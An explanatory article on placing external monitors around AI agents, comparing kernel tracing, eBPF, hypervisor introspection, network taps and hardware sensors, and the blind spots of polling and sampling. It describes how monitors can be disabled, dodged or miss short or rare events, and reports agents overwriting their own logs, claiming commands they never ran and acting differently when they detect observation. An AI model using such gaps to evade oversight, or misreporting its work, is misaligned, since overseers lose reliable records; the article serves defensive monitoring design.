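# Monitoring an AI system's file, network and process activity from outside, with little disturbance

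## What an operating-system monitor records about an AI system

An AI agent combines a language model with an ordinary program, the harness, which passes text to and from the model and carries out the actions the model requests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation the harness offers, such as editing a file or running a command. Coding agents like Claude Code and Codex repair programs, run tests and install software this way.

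An agent must ask the operating system to open files, start other programs and send data over a network. An observer can record those requests at the operating system without changing the agent or relying on its own account of its work. An external monitor is a recorder that runs outside the agent and its harness and needs no cooperation from either. Ideally, it would record everything without disturbing anything, but these aims conflict because each extra event it records takes some of the machine's time.

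### The kernel and the programs above it

The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system. It runs in kernel space, with direct access to memory, disks and network hardware. All other software, such as a harness, browser or compiler, runs in user space, where the processor blocks such access. A running program is called a process, and other processes cannot normally read its memory. A process can start further processes, called child processes, and the kernel records the parent of each one.

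To do anything outside its own memory, such as open a file or start a program, a process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. When the kernel opens a file, it returns a file descriptor, a small number that the process uses to refer to that file in later calls. A process also uses a file descriptor to refer to a socket, which is one end of a network connection.

A process has few ways to bypass system calls. Pirch and colleagues point out that almost every attempt to read stored data uses a single call, `read`. The exception they name is memory mapping, in which the kernel makes a file's contents appear in the process's own memory. The process can then read them without any further call, so a system-call monitor records the mapping but not the later reads.

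A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the computer, with its own files, process list and network. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel. All containers on a computer share its kernel, so one monitor there can record the system calls of every container. Programs in a virtual machine make their system calls to that machine's own kernel, so a monitor outside it can record mostly disk and network traffic.

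Coding agents often work in containers. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes a common layout in which each coding request gets its own container for running commands, separate from the container that coordinates the calls to the model. The tools inside are common in software development. *AgentCgroup* (2026) lists compilers, test runners and package managers.

### Where the model runs and where its actions happen

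According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes Claude, the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

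*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness, a program on the user's computer, sends web requests to the model and runs shell commands locally. One sample tool call contains little more than the name `shell`, the command `cat README.md` (print that file) and a directory to run it in. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

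An agent's model usually runs on its provider's servers, while the agent changes files and starts programs on another machine, such as a laptop or a rented container. An operating-system monitor records activity on that second machine. Its only record of the provider's servers is an encrypted network connection, with its times and the amount of data transferred. It cannot record the computation that leads the model to pick one command over another.

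An AI system's actions do not always happen on the user's computer. Anthropic's guide lists tools, such as web search and code execution, that run on Anthropic's servers. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a similar service at OpenAI, which runs the model's shell commands in a container it hosts. A monitor on the user's computer would record none of those commands. The harness can also run separately from both the user's computer and the container. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that first kept the harness, its log and the working environment in one container. The engineers later moved the harness out, and it now calls the container as it would any other tool. A monitor of that container would still record the commands but no longer the harness. Whoever sets up a monitor therefore first has to find out which kernel carries out the tool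 calls.

### One request, followed down to system calls

Suppose a developer types "find and fix the failing test" into a coding agent on a laptop. The project is written in C, and the harness runs on the same laptop. The model's first reply contains a request to run the shell command `make test | tail -20`, which builds the project, runs its tests and keeps the last twenty lines of output. The harness starts a shell, which interprets the command and starts `make` and `tail`. A few seconds later, another reply contains a request to change a source file.

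An external monitor might record the following. The log is invented, and it leaves out most of what a real one would contain.

```
#  time          pid   parent  program    call     argument                        result
1  14:03:07.210  4100  3980    harness    connect  203.0.113.10, port 443          ok
2  14:03:11.482  4127  4100    bash       execve   bash -c "make test | tail -20"  ok
3  14:03:11.497  4128  4127    make       execve   make test                       ok
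4  14:03:11.530  4131  4128    gcc        execve   gcc -c src/date.c               ok
5  14:03:11.534  4132  4131    cc1        openat   src/date.c, for reading         fd 3
6  14:03:12.905  4140  4128    run_tests  execve   ./run_tests                     ok
7  14:03:12.911  4140  4128    run_tests  connect  198.51.100.7, port 443          ok
8  14:03:31.046  4100  3980    harness    openat   src/date.c, for writing         fd 21
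```

The "pid" column gives each process's number, and the "parent" column gives the number of the process that started it. The call `execve` loads a program into a process, `openat` opens a file, and `connect` opens a network connection. The abbreviation "fd" stands for file descriptor.

In line 1 the harness contacts the model's provider. The log records nothing for the four seconds before line 2, while the model produces its reply on another machine. Then the shell starts `make`, `make` starts the compiler `gcc`, and `gcc` starts a helper, `cc1`, which opens the source file. Line 6 shows the test program, which connects to a server in line 7. In line 8 the harness opens the source file to change it. The process number is the same as in line 1 because this harness edits files itself instead of starting another program to do it.

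Neither `gcc` nor the server at 198.51.100.7 appeared in the model's reply. Those events came from the project's build instructions and the test program, but the monitor still records them because they also go through the kernel. Real logs are much longer than eight lines. In a security test described in *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an agent fetched and built a C project. The monitor collected 521 events, which the software then merged into 37.

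The log does not record the purpose of each step. Line 7 would look the same whether the test program was downloading a table of time zones or sending the source code to a stranger. Line 8 may be the start of a proper repair, or of a change that merely makes the test pass. The semantic gap is this distance between a low-level record and what the agent was trying to do. Zheng and colleagues illustrate it with a request much like the one above, to find and fix a bug in a login module, which turns into file reads, a compiler run and a Python run. An analyst can study the source code of conventional software beforehand to learn what it is for, but an agent's aim is a sentence in ordinary language, and the agent produces its commands only as it works.

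They also argue that a system monitor cannot tell an agent that writes a data-analysis script from a compromised agent that writes a malicious one. That seems too strong as a general rule. File names, network addresses and command lines contain a lot of information, and anyone who knows the project could guess from line 2 what the agent was doing. But the guess depends on knowing the project, and it becomes less reliable further down the log.

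### The harness's own log

The harness usually keeps a log too. For the same half minute, it could contain the developer's sentence, the model's request to run `make test | tail -20`, the twenty lines of output and the exact text of the edit. These entries would show much of the purpose missing from the monitor's record. The harness log would lack the events in lines 3 to 7 of that record, except for anything the programs printed in those twenty lines of output.

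The general reason, according to *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is that a log of this type contains only the events that the application's own code exposes. Scripts written on the spot, compiled programs and child processes may run without leaving an entry. In a controlled test, one process influenced another through a file, and the paper's kernel-level monitor reconstructed a chain of events that was missing from the application's log. Delayed work can also go unrecorded. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that schedules a job to run an hour later. The harness's log can record the scheduling, but the operating system's scheduler starts the job, perhaps after the agent has exited.

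A harness logs only the events and details selected in its settings, even when it can observe more. Claude Code can export a record of each prompt, model request, error and tool result, but only if someone turns the export on. By default, the export omits details including the text of prompts and shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page. It would therefore record that a tool had returned a result, but not the command `make test`. Claude Code also does not pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so they do not automatically report to the same place. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a more complete session log, which *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes as an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result. Any such log may still lack the model's full reasoning. In Bolin's example, the harness receives a short summary of the reasoning and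 an encrypted block.

An agent's own logs and reports are not always reliable. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose assistants of the OpenClaw family, open-source agents that run in the user's own environment. They found that most such agents write their logs to a simple file that the agent's own tools can overwrite, and their attempt to tamper with the log succeeded on three of the four. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that an agent can also claim to have run a command that it never ran. In its experiments on three command-line agents, the process kept running after it was reported stopped.

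If the model had written "all tests now pass" but the invented log had no line like line 6 after the edit, a reader would have grounds to doubt the claim. This inference works only if the monitor would have recorded such an event, so a missing event is very weak evidence when the monitor may have dropped events under load.

### The probe effect

The probe effect is a change in a system's timing or behaviour caused by measuring it. The term comes from electronics, where a test probe adds a little capacitance or resistance to the circuit. In software, attaching a debugger can change a program's timing enough to make a deadlock, in which two parts of the program block each other forever, disappear. In an AI agent, the effect takes two forms that need separate tests.

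A monitor can disturb a run by changing its timing. To record line 5, it has to run its own instructions, copy the file name and store the result, which uses processor time and memory that the observed programs then can't use. The delay is usually too small to matter. But if the failing test is sensitive to timing, it may pass under observation and leave the agent looking for a fault that no longer appears. A delay can also affect commands that have time limits. Bolin describes Codex's shell tool as accepting a time limit for each command. If the monitor slows a command enough to exceed its limit, the model receives a different result and may take a different next step, even though it hasn't detected the monitor.

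The other form is a change in behaviour because the AI notices the monitor. An agent that lists the running processes to find a stuck server may see the recorder's name, or its instructions may mention that someone keeps a log. If the model concludes from this that it is being tested or watched, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave differently. If it does, the record is accurate for that run but misleading about runs that nobody observes. Keeping the slowdown small does not prevent this, because the AI can still notice a monitor that barely slows it.

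Both forms are hard to measure because, as Bao and colleagues note, an agent turns the same request into a different set of actions on each run. A difference between one run with the monitor and one without it may be due to chance, and only repeated runs of each can separate the monitor's effect from the agent's ordinary variation.

Any monitor that runs as software on the same machine as the agent adds some overhead. Newer methods such as eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, reduce this overhead but don't eliminate it; Bao and colleagues measured up to 8% extra running time for their own tool. An observer could avoid the overhead by recording only network traffic from a separate device, but would then miss the process and file activity, which makes up six of the eight lines above. The practical aim is to keep the disturbance small, and to confirm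 that by measuring it on the kind of work the agent actually does.

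## Choosing where to place the monitor

A monitor can be a process running beside the agent, a circuit board on the computer's disk cable, or something in between. Placing it farther from the agent usually makes the record harder for the monitored system to alter and takes less of that system's processor time. It also makes the record less informative about what the system was doing. For example, a tracing process records that a compiler opened `src/date.c`, while a board on the disk cable records only that the computer read certain sectors.

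### A tracing process on the same machine

Linux lets one process trace another through the `ptrace` system call. According to the *ptrace(2)* manual page, the tracer can observe and control the other process and read and change its memory. Debuggers use `ptrace`, and so does `strace`, a common tool for listing a program's system calls.

The tracer lets the traced process run until its next system call. The kernel stops the process as the call begins, and the tracer reads the arguments. When the tracer resumes the process, the kernel carries out the call and stops the process again so that the tracer can read the result. In the invented log above, `cc1` would have stopped once before the kernel opened `src/date.c` and once afterwards.

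These two stops make `ptrace` slow. An ordinary system call crosses from the process into the kernel and back. At each stop, the kernel must also set the traced process aside, switch to the tracer, wait for it to finish and switch back. In *strace wow much syscall*, Gregg (2014) compares this to putting traffic metering lights on the application. The tracer also makes its own system calls while the process waits. The basic request for reading the traced process's memory returns one word, which is eight bytes on a 64-bit machine, so a tracer that relied on it would need five requests to copy a forty-character file name.

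In *Ptrace and You*, gatowololo tested a worst case, a program that only requests its own process ID, ten million times. It took 0.82 seconds alone and 13.18 seconds under tracing, about 16 times as long. The ratio is this high because the kernel handles this call almost instantly. Tracing added about 1.2 microseconds per call. At that rate, a program making 1,000 calls a second would take about 0.1% longer, and one making 200,000 would take about 25% longer. Tracing would therefore hardly slow an agent that is waiting for its model's reply, but it could slow a large build a lot. A tracer that reads file names at each stop would add more delay than this test suggests.

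The record contains system calls and signals (short notices the kernel delivers to a process), but not individual network packets. The tracer also has to ask the kernel to attach it to new child processes. Otherwise, the record of `make test` would end at the shell and leave out the compiler and the test program.

A tracer is an ordinary process, so anyone with administrator rights on the machine can stop it or edit its output. The kernel can be set to kill the traced processes if the tracer exits, which prevents unrecorded activity but also means that a crash in the monitor ends the agent's work. A thread can have only one tracer, so if a coding agent starts a debugger while being traced, the debugger may fail. The main reason to accept these drawbacks is that `ptrace` is the only mechanism left in places such as serverless containers, where the customer cannot reach the host, according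 to *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026).

### The kernel that the agent runs on

A monitor inside the kernel attaches its code to a hook and copies the details of a call while the call is in progress. This avoids most of the slowdown that `ptrace` causes, because the monitored process does not wait for another process to wake up and reply. The record is as detailed as the invented log, and it can cover every process on that kernel.

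By default, only an administrator can load or remove such code. This protects the record from an agent with ordinary rights, but not from one with administrator rights on the same kernel. An agent on a developer's laptop may well have those rights, and could stop the monitor by accident, for example while killing processes that use too much memory. Continuously copying the record to another machine protects the part already copied.

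### The host beneath a container or virtual machine

Separating the agent from the kernel that holds the monitor solves much of this problem, but how well it works depends on which kernel handles the agent's system calls. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four arrangements for agents. The first, a standard Docker container, shares the host's kernel, but administrator rights inside the container need not extend to the host. In the second, a program such as gVisor acts as an additional kernel and handles most of the container's calls. A monitor on the host's kernel then mostly records gVisor's activity, so monitoring the agent's calls requires a monitor inside the gVisor layer. The third arrangement puts the container in a virtual machine. The fourth, a confidential container, also places that virtual machine in hardware-protected memory to hide its contents from the host,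 so an outside monitor loses most of its access.

A monitor on the host is only as safe as the boundary around the agent. Lu and colleagues count 37 published vulnerabilities in Docker over ten years, five of them rated above 9 out of 10 for severity, against one in gVisor. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in security, since people use and examine Docker far more. Their design combines a user-space kernel with eBPF programs that check each system call, but they report no measurements of it.

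An observer can monitor a virtual machine through virtual machine introspection, which means reading its memory and disk activity from the hypervisor, the software that runs it. *LO-PHI*, a malware analysis system that Spensky, Hu and Leach presented in 2016, did this with QEMU/KVM, a widely used open-source hypervisor. It read the guest machine's memory through a socket on the host and used hooks in the code that emulates the guest's disk. Each hook copied the data and handed it to a separate thread, so the guest barely had to wait. The researchers found no consistent effect on disk speed.

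The semantic gap is wider here because the observer receives bytes and disk sectors, and has to reconstruct processes and files from them before asking what the agent was trying to do. That reconstruction assumes that the guest's kernel arranges its data in the usual way. A program that controls the kernel can change this arrangement and make the reconstructed record wrong without touching the monitor.

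### Whether a virtual machine can pass for real hardware

A program may also be able to detect that it is running in a virtual machine. *Compatibility is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) argued that nobody can build a hypervisor that a determined examiner would mistake for real hardware. Some differences are in the emulated hardware. VMware always presented the same old chipset, so a guest could find two AMD Opteron processors and 8 GB of memory on an Intel board from the 1990s. A hypervisor also occupies part of the processor's caches, leaving less for the guest, and makes some operations slower or less consistent in their timing than on a real machine.

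A hypervisor could slow the guest's clock to hide the delays, but the durations of all operations would have to stay consistent with one another. In the limit, that means simulating the whole machine cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues put the running time of such simulators at around 25,000 times normal. Any network connection would still give the guest an outside clock, and the two clocks would drift further apart the more time the hypervisor spent hiding the delays.

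I think that argument holds for the disguise, but much less follows for monitoring.

 

Garfinkel and colleagues conclude that detecting virtual machines will matter less as they spread, since malware that refuses to run in them gives up many valuable targets. Similarly, when companies routinely run agents in containers and virtual machines, being in one is weak evidence of being watched. To detect monitoring, an agent would have to tell a virtual machine with a monitor from one without, and the disk tests in LO-PHI found no consistent difference between the two.

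However, some malware still checked for virtual machines or debuggers in 2016. Spensky and colleagues ran 213 labelled samples, and 66 contained such checks. None of the 66 checked for QEMU/KVM, so all of them ran in full. This is only modestly reassuring for anyone monitoring an AI, because a language model can weigh many more clues than a fixed list of product names.

### A separate processor on the network card

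Some server network cards have their own processor, memory and operating system. Since the server's outside traffic passes through the card, software on the card can copy or count packets without using the server's main processor. Spensky and colleagues cite earlier systems that also moved the monitor to separate hardware, either by running checks on a separate processor or by reading the hard disk through an add-in card.

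Administrator rights on the server do not automatically give control of the card, although this depends on the configuration. If the server can reload the card's software, the separation gives little protection. The card's record contains addresses, times and sizes, and the contents of unencrypted packets. Packets do not include the number of the process that sent them, so line 7 of the invented log would no longer be linked to the test program. Traffic between two containers on the same server may never reach the card.

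### A tap on the network cable

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. The simplest optical version joins the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light goes to the recorder. It has no software for the monitored system to attack and adds no delay, but it weakens the signal. Altering the record requires physical access to the tap or control of the recorder. The tap reveals no more about what the traffic means than the network card does, and it misses any data that leaves by another route.

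Network taps are established technology. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to tap, timestamp and capture its network traffic, according to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper proposes taps for a harder task, in which two rival states have agreed on rules for AI. One state, the verifier, wants evidence of what the other, the prover, runs in its data centres, but the prover does not want to reveal its models or its customers' data.

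The design separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Taps sit on the frontend link, which carries requests and replies in and out of a group of AI servers. Each tap computes a hash of every batch of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The prover and the verifier both receive the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover has to enter the matching data into an evaluation room, which is inside the prover's facility and has no outside connection. Each side has computers in the room that it trusts. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the claimed computation and compare their results. Only a minimal verdict leaves the room. If the prover can't supply data that match a hash, it fails the challenge.

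This arrangement lets the taps stay very simple, with fixed circuits in place of programmable software, while the complicated work happens elsewhere and on a small sample. If a share *p* of the workloads breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of workloads are violations, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching at least one with 300 checks. If 0.1% are, it needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers don't depend on the total number of workloads, so a larger data centre does not need more checks. They do assume that the verifier recognises a violation whenever it checks one, which is much easier when the violation is running a model that is not on the approved list than when it is a conversation that assisted a fraud.

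The scheme is still a proposal, and Cankaya describes it as a working draft open to correction. Nobody yet knows how much of the traffic leaving an AI server the evaluators could reproduce from the server's inputs, or whether simple optical splitting works at the speeds of the fastest internal links. A hardware fault could also cause a mismatch, so the two states would need to agree on how to investigate mismatches. The taps need no cooperation from the AI, but the evaluation depends on the operator to keep and supply the data, so the scheme is only partly an external monitor in the sense used here.

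### Sensors on physical memory and disk lines

LO-PHI also has sensors for physical machines that need no software on the observed computer. The memory sensor is a card in one of the computer's PCIe expansion slots. It uses direct memory access, which lets devices read main memory without going through the processor. The disk sensor sits on the SATA cable between the computer and its disk and copies the traffic. Both sensors send their data over a network to a separate analysis machine. A small controller that emulates a keyboard and mouse starts the program under test.

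To reconstruct the processes from memory, Spensky and colleagues copied it before and after each run. They used Volatility, a forensic program that interprets operating systems' data structures, to list the processes, open sockets and loaded drivers in each copy, and then compared the lists. They also ran a harmless program ten times to identify changes that happen anyway, and filtered those out.

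The disk took more work. Modern disks reorder requests to save time, so the software first had to match replies to requests. It then reduced the traffic to a series of operations, each with a type (read or write), starting sector, number of sectors and data. A modified version of the forensic tool Sleuthkit applied these operations one by one to a known copy of the disk and reported what changed in the file system. When someone created a text file on the desktop and renamed it `LO-PHI.txt`, the output showed both steps, along with the old file record that Windows had reused.

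LO-PHI's developers tested it on a rootkit they wrote, a program that alters the kernel to hide files and processes. LO-PHI found the rootkit's hidden server process, open socket, driver and changes to the kernel's tables. A monitor that relied on the altered kernel's list of processes could have missed the server.

The measured artefacts (traces that a program on the machine could in principle notice) were small for memory and larger for the disk. Memory speed differed from the normal median by at most 0.4%, and Spensky and colleagues could not firmly attribute even that to the sensor. Disk reads slowed by up to 3.7% and writes by up to 14.5%. This happened when the disk produced data faster than the sensor's network link could carry it, so the sensor had to slow the disk down. Their benchmark was designed to cause this, and they rarely saw it in normal use. The memory sensor's card also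 appears in the computer's list of devices. They argue that malware could not use these traces because it had never run on the machine without the sensors and had nothing to compare with. That argument is weaker for an agent that works on the same machine for weeks, before and after someone installs the sensors.

The record also has gaps. Memory changes while the card is reading it, so a copy combines data from slightly different moments. A program can create and delete a file before the operating system writes it to disk, so the disk sensor misses it. Many newer computers can also block devices from reading memory freely, and the observer would have to turn that protection off. Memory size may be the greatest obstacle today. At the 14 MB per second measured in tests, copying a server's terabyte of memory would take about 20 hours. Even at the 3 GB per second cited as possible for PCIe, it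 would take more than five minutes.

### The positions compared, and two choices

| Position | What it records | What it disturbs | Who could alter the record | What is missing, besides purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing process | System calls and signals of traced processes | Stops each process twice per call | An administrator of the machine | Packets, untraced processes |
| Agent's own kernel | Processes, files and connections | A short delay per recorded event | An administrator of that kernel | Little |
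| Host beneath a container | The same, if the container uses the host's kernel | The same | A host administrator, or a program that escapes the container | Little |
| Host beneath a virtual machine | Raw memory, disk and network activity | Little, if the host has spare capacity | A host administrator; a corrupted guest kernel can mislead the reconstruction | Process and file names, until rebuilt |
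| Network card processor | Packets that pass through the card | Almost none of the server's processor time | Whoever controls the card's software | Processes, local files, encrypted content |
| Cable tap | Packets on that cable | Signal strength | Someone with access to the tap or recorder | Processes, local files, encrypted content |
| Memory and disk sensors | Raw memory and disk sectors | Disk writes under heavy load | Someone with physical access; a corrupted kernel can mislead the reconstruction | Names, until rebuilt; short-lived changes |

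For a coding agent that runs its commands in a Docker container on a company's own server, the best place for the monitor is the host's kernel. A monitor there records the compilers and test programs by name, and these are the programs that `ptrace` would slow the most. The container should have no administrator rights on the host, and the monitor should send its record to another machine. A second record from the network card or a network tap is a useful check, because a connection that appears only there points to a gap in the kernel's record. If the company later moves the agent into a virtual machine, the detailed monitor has to move into that machine's kernel, with the host's disk and network records as the check. On a rented serverless platform, `ptrace` may be the only option.

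A training cluster is harder to monitor because most of the computation happens on accelerators, the specialised chips that train models, which exchange data over a fast internal network without a system call for each transfer. A kernel monitor would record who logged in, which job started and which data files it opened, but very little of the training itself. Those records and a record of traffic at the cluster's edge may be enough for a company watching its own cluster. The kernel monitor should record only infrequent events such as logins and job starts, since the machines in a large training run often wait for one another at every step, and a delay on one server can delay the others.

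An outside party that doubts the company can't rely on those kernel records, because the company's administrators control every server. It would need physically guarded taps, similar to those in Cankaya's proposal. For a cluster that only answers users' requests, the taps could surround groups of a few hundred accelerators. Training spreads over many more, so the taps might have to surround the whole cluster. Otherwise, they would have to cover the internal network, which carries so much data that they would probably have to sample it. If the training includes agents that practise with tools in containers, the container hosts need the same kernel monitor as the coding agent.

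## Recording every event or taking samples

Even a monitor in the kernel can slow a large build noticeably if it records every system call. Observers have four cheaper methods:

- Polling reads the system's current state at intervals, for example the list of running processes or the files in a directory.
- Processor sampling interrupts the processor at intervals and notes what it is running.
- Event sampling keeps a random fraction of events, such as 1 in 100 file reads.
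- In-kernel counting registers every event but gives the recorder only totals.

All four can measure how much of something happened, but they differ widely in how likely they are to reveal an event that happened only once. Observers of an AI often most want to find such events.

### Polling the process table or file system

Polling needs no hooks. The monitor reads the kernel's process table (the list of running processes) at intervals, such as once a second, and compares it with the previous reading. It misses any process that starts and ends between two readings.

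The chance of catching a process depends on its lifetime, L, and the interval between polls, T. If the process starts at a random moment, the wait until the next poll is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The poll catches the process if that wait is shorter than L, so

P = min(1, L/T)

A command that runs for 20 milliseconds has a 2% chance of appearing in once-a-second polls. Agents run many commands this short, such as those that print a small file. If an agent runs fifty of them at independent moments, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The polls would still miss nearly all of them, because they catch one in fifty on average. If a script runs all fifty back to back, they take exactly one second, so the polls catch exactly one.

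Faster polling catches more short commands but uses more processor time. Catching 95% of 20-millisecond commands requires polling about every 21 milliseconds (20 ÷ 0.95), or almost 50 times a second. If each poll took 5 milliseconds of processor time, polling would occupy about a quarter of a processor core, even while the agent was only waiting for its model's reply. A hook on process starts uses almost no processor time during such waits.

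Polling works much better for changes that last. L in the formula is then how long the change stays in place. A file that the agent creates and never deletes will appear in the next snapshot of the directory, even if the monitor takes only one an hour. The edit in line 8 of the invented log would appear too, unless someone reversed it first. But a snapshot contains only the result. Ten edits look like one, a temporary file may leave nothing behind, and the snapshot does not identify the process that made the change.

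### Interrupting the processor

A profiler measures which code uses a computer's time, usually by sampling what the processor is running. *Continuous Profiling* (Anderson, Berc and colleagues, 1997) describes an influential one, the Digital Continuous Profiling Infrastructure (DCPI), which Digital Equipment Corporation built to run permanently on computers in everyday use. The processor's hardware counted clock cycles and interrupted whatever was running about every 63,000 cycles. DCPI then recorded the number of the process and the address of its next instruction. On a 333 MHz processor, this produced about 5,200 samples a second, and most workloads slowed by 1–3%. DCPI had to handle each interrupt quickly, because 1,000 cycles of work per sample would have used more than 1.5% of the processor's time.

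The polling formula applies here too, except that L is now the processor time a program uses. A command that computes for 20 milliseconds would appear in about 100 of DCPI's samples. But a program waiting for a server's reply uses no processor time, so it doesn't appear while it waits. In line 7 of the invented log, the test program opens a network connection. If opening the connection took 50 microseconds of processor time, sampling 5,200 times a second would catch it about a quarter of the time, and sampling 97 times a second would catch it about once in 200. A sample that caught it would contain only an instruction address, which might show that the program was running network code but not which server it contacted.

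Processor sampling records an agent's individual actions poorly, but it is a good way to notice a long computation that nobody asked for, such as a program that trains a model or mines cryptocurrency in the background.

### When regular samples meet regular activity

The polling formula assumes that a process starts at a random moment relative to the polls, which may not hold when both follow a clock. Suppose a scheduled job runs a 20-millisecond command at the start of every minute, and the monitor polls once a second. Sixty seconds is a whole number of polling intervals, so the command always falls at the same point between polls.

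The command runs 1,440 times a day. Polls at random times would catch it about 29 times. If the polls are synchronized with the command, they catch it either every time or never, and never is 49 times as likely. An observer who counts each sighting as one second of running time would then estimate either zero or 24 minutes, when the command ran for 29 seconds. Small delays in a real system make the synchronization less exact, but the observer cannot rely on them to end it.

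Random intervals prevent samples from staying in step with a loop in the program. After every interrupt, DCPI loaded a new pseudorandom number into the counter, so that the next interval was between 60K and 64K cycles long (K is 1,024 here). These small variations add up. At 5,200 interrupts a second, any fixed relation between the interrupts and a loop disappears in well under a second.

With so little variation, a monitor that polls once a second would need around ten minutes to get the same effect. A better method is to divide time into one-second slots and poll at a random moment in each. The chance of catching a short process is then very close to L/T, whatever schedule the process runs on. But consecutive polls can be almost two seconds apart, so only a process that lasts at least two seconds is certain to be caught.

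### Continuous profilers since DCPI

Google later extended DCPI's approach to whole data centres, and *Google-Wide Profiling* (Rus, Ren and Shi, 2010) reported stable, accurate profiles with negligible overhead. The system sampled machines as well as events, with a collector that picked machines at random and profiled each for a few minutes, using hardware counters much as DCPI had. According to the paper, profiling every machine continuously at a normal rate would have used too many resources, while a much lower rate would have left too few samples to study any one machine.

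The engineers set the sampling rates so that a machine lost less than a few per cent of its performance while the collector was profiling it. Across all machines, the overhead was below 0.01%, so the collector must have profiled very few machines at once. If profiling slowed a machine by 2%, for example, an average overhead of 0.01% would mean that one machine in 200 was being profiled at any time. This is enough to find out which code uses the most processor time across a company, but an agent that works on one machine for an afternoon could easily finish before the collector profiles that machine.

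Current profilers often run on every machine but sample much less often than DCPI did. *What is Continuous Profiling*, documentation from the profiler vendor Polar Signals, gives 19 samples a second as an example. A sample configuration in Grafana Labs' *eBPF profiler* uses 97. Both numbers are prime, presumably to keep the samples out of step with activity that recurs 10 or 100 times a second. Unlike DCPI's samples, these include the call stack, the chain of functions that led to the current instruction. The profiler in Grafana's example comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for monitoring data. OpenTelemetry (2026) gives 1% of processor time and 250 MB of memory as the upper limits in its own tests. Its shared format for profiles is still in alpha, and OpenTelemetry advises against using it for critical production work.

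Some profilers also adjust their own sampling rates. Meta's *Strobelight* (2025) describes a profiler that starts cautiously on a new service, checks the next day how many samples it collected, and adjusts its probability of running to approach a target (40,000 samples an hour in one example). It runs at random times because profiling at noon every day would hide how traffic varies. Grafana Labs says its *Adaptive Profiles* (2026) takes more detailed and more frequent samples when an anomaly appears.

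Adaptive sampling works well for performance faults, which tend to last long enough for the profiler to react. It works less well for monitoring what an agent does, because the profiler records extra detail only after an anomaly, and an agent that copies one small file causes no anomaly in processor use.

### Keeping a random fraction of events

A monitor can also attach to a hook and keep each event with probability p. If an event happens k times, the chance of keeping at least one record of it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as with the spot checks in the data-centre proposal. If the monitor keeps 1% of events and an agent opens a particular file three times, that chance is about 3%. An agent may even do something a hundred times or more without any of it appearing in a 1% sample.

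Totals are much easier. To estimate how many events occurred, the observer divides the number of kept events by p. For N events, the standard error of this estimate, as a share of N, is

√((1 − p)/(pN))

If an agent's programs read files a million times, a 1% sample contains about 10,000 of those reads. Multiplying that by 100 gives an estimate with a standard error of about 1%, so it will usually be within 2% of the true count. If the agent opened a particular file three times, the same method estimates zero opens 97% of the time and at least 100 otherwise, so no run gives the correct count, even though the estimates average three over many runs.

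*Sampling v. tracing* describes a similar weakness in performance work. Sampling profilers merge events into averages, so they are bad at explaining occasional very slow requests. Engineers at Google built a framework for such cases that traces "every" event.

Event sampling also breaks chains of events. In the invented log, the shell starts `make`, `make` starts the test program, and the test program opens a connection. If the monitor keeps each event independently with a probability of 1%, it keeps all three only one time in a million. A better scheme decides once per task whether to keep all of that task's events. Google's Fathom does this for requests that one program sends to another over a network. *Waiting at the front door* (Sundberg, Brunstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fathom follows only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 128,000 requests, but collects times at several points on both machines.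 The equivalent for coding agents is to record a random selection of sessions in full, which keeps the chains in those sessions intact but leaves no record of the others.

Sampling reduces overhead by less than the share of events it drops. The kernel has to run a little code at every event to decide whether to keep it, so, as Sundberg and colleagues point out, some of the overhead grows with the number of events at any sampling rate. If, for example, the decision took 50 nanoseconds and a full record took 1,000, keeping 1% of events would take an average of 60 nanoseconds per event, which is 6% of the time needed to record everything.

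### Counting inside the kernel

An eBPF program at a kernel hook can count every event instead of taking samples. For each event, it adds one to a counter in a map, a data structure through which the kernel and user-space programs exchange data (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*). The recorder collects the totals from time to time, so more activity makes the totals larger but adds little data.

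Sundberg and colleagues built a tool on this principle, called netstacklat, which measures how long incoming packets wait inside a server before an application reads them. The kernel marks each packet with its arrival time. At four points on the packet's path, an eBPF program subtracts that time from the current time and adds one to the matching bin of a histogram. Each bin is twice as wide as the one before it, so 35 bins cover waits from a nanosecond to 17 seconds. The wide bins reduce precision, and an estimate taken from the middle of a bin can be wrong by up to a third.

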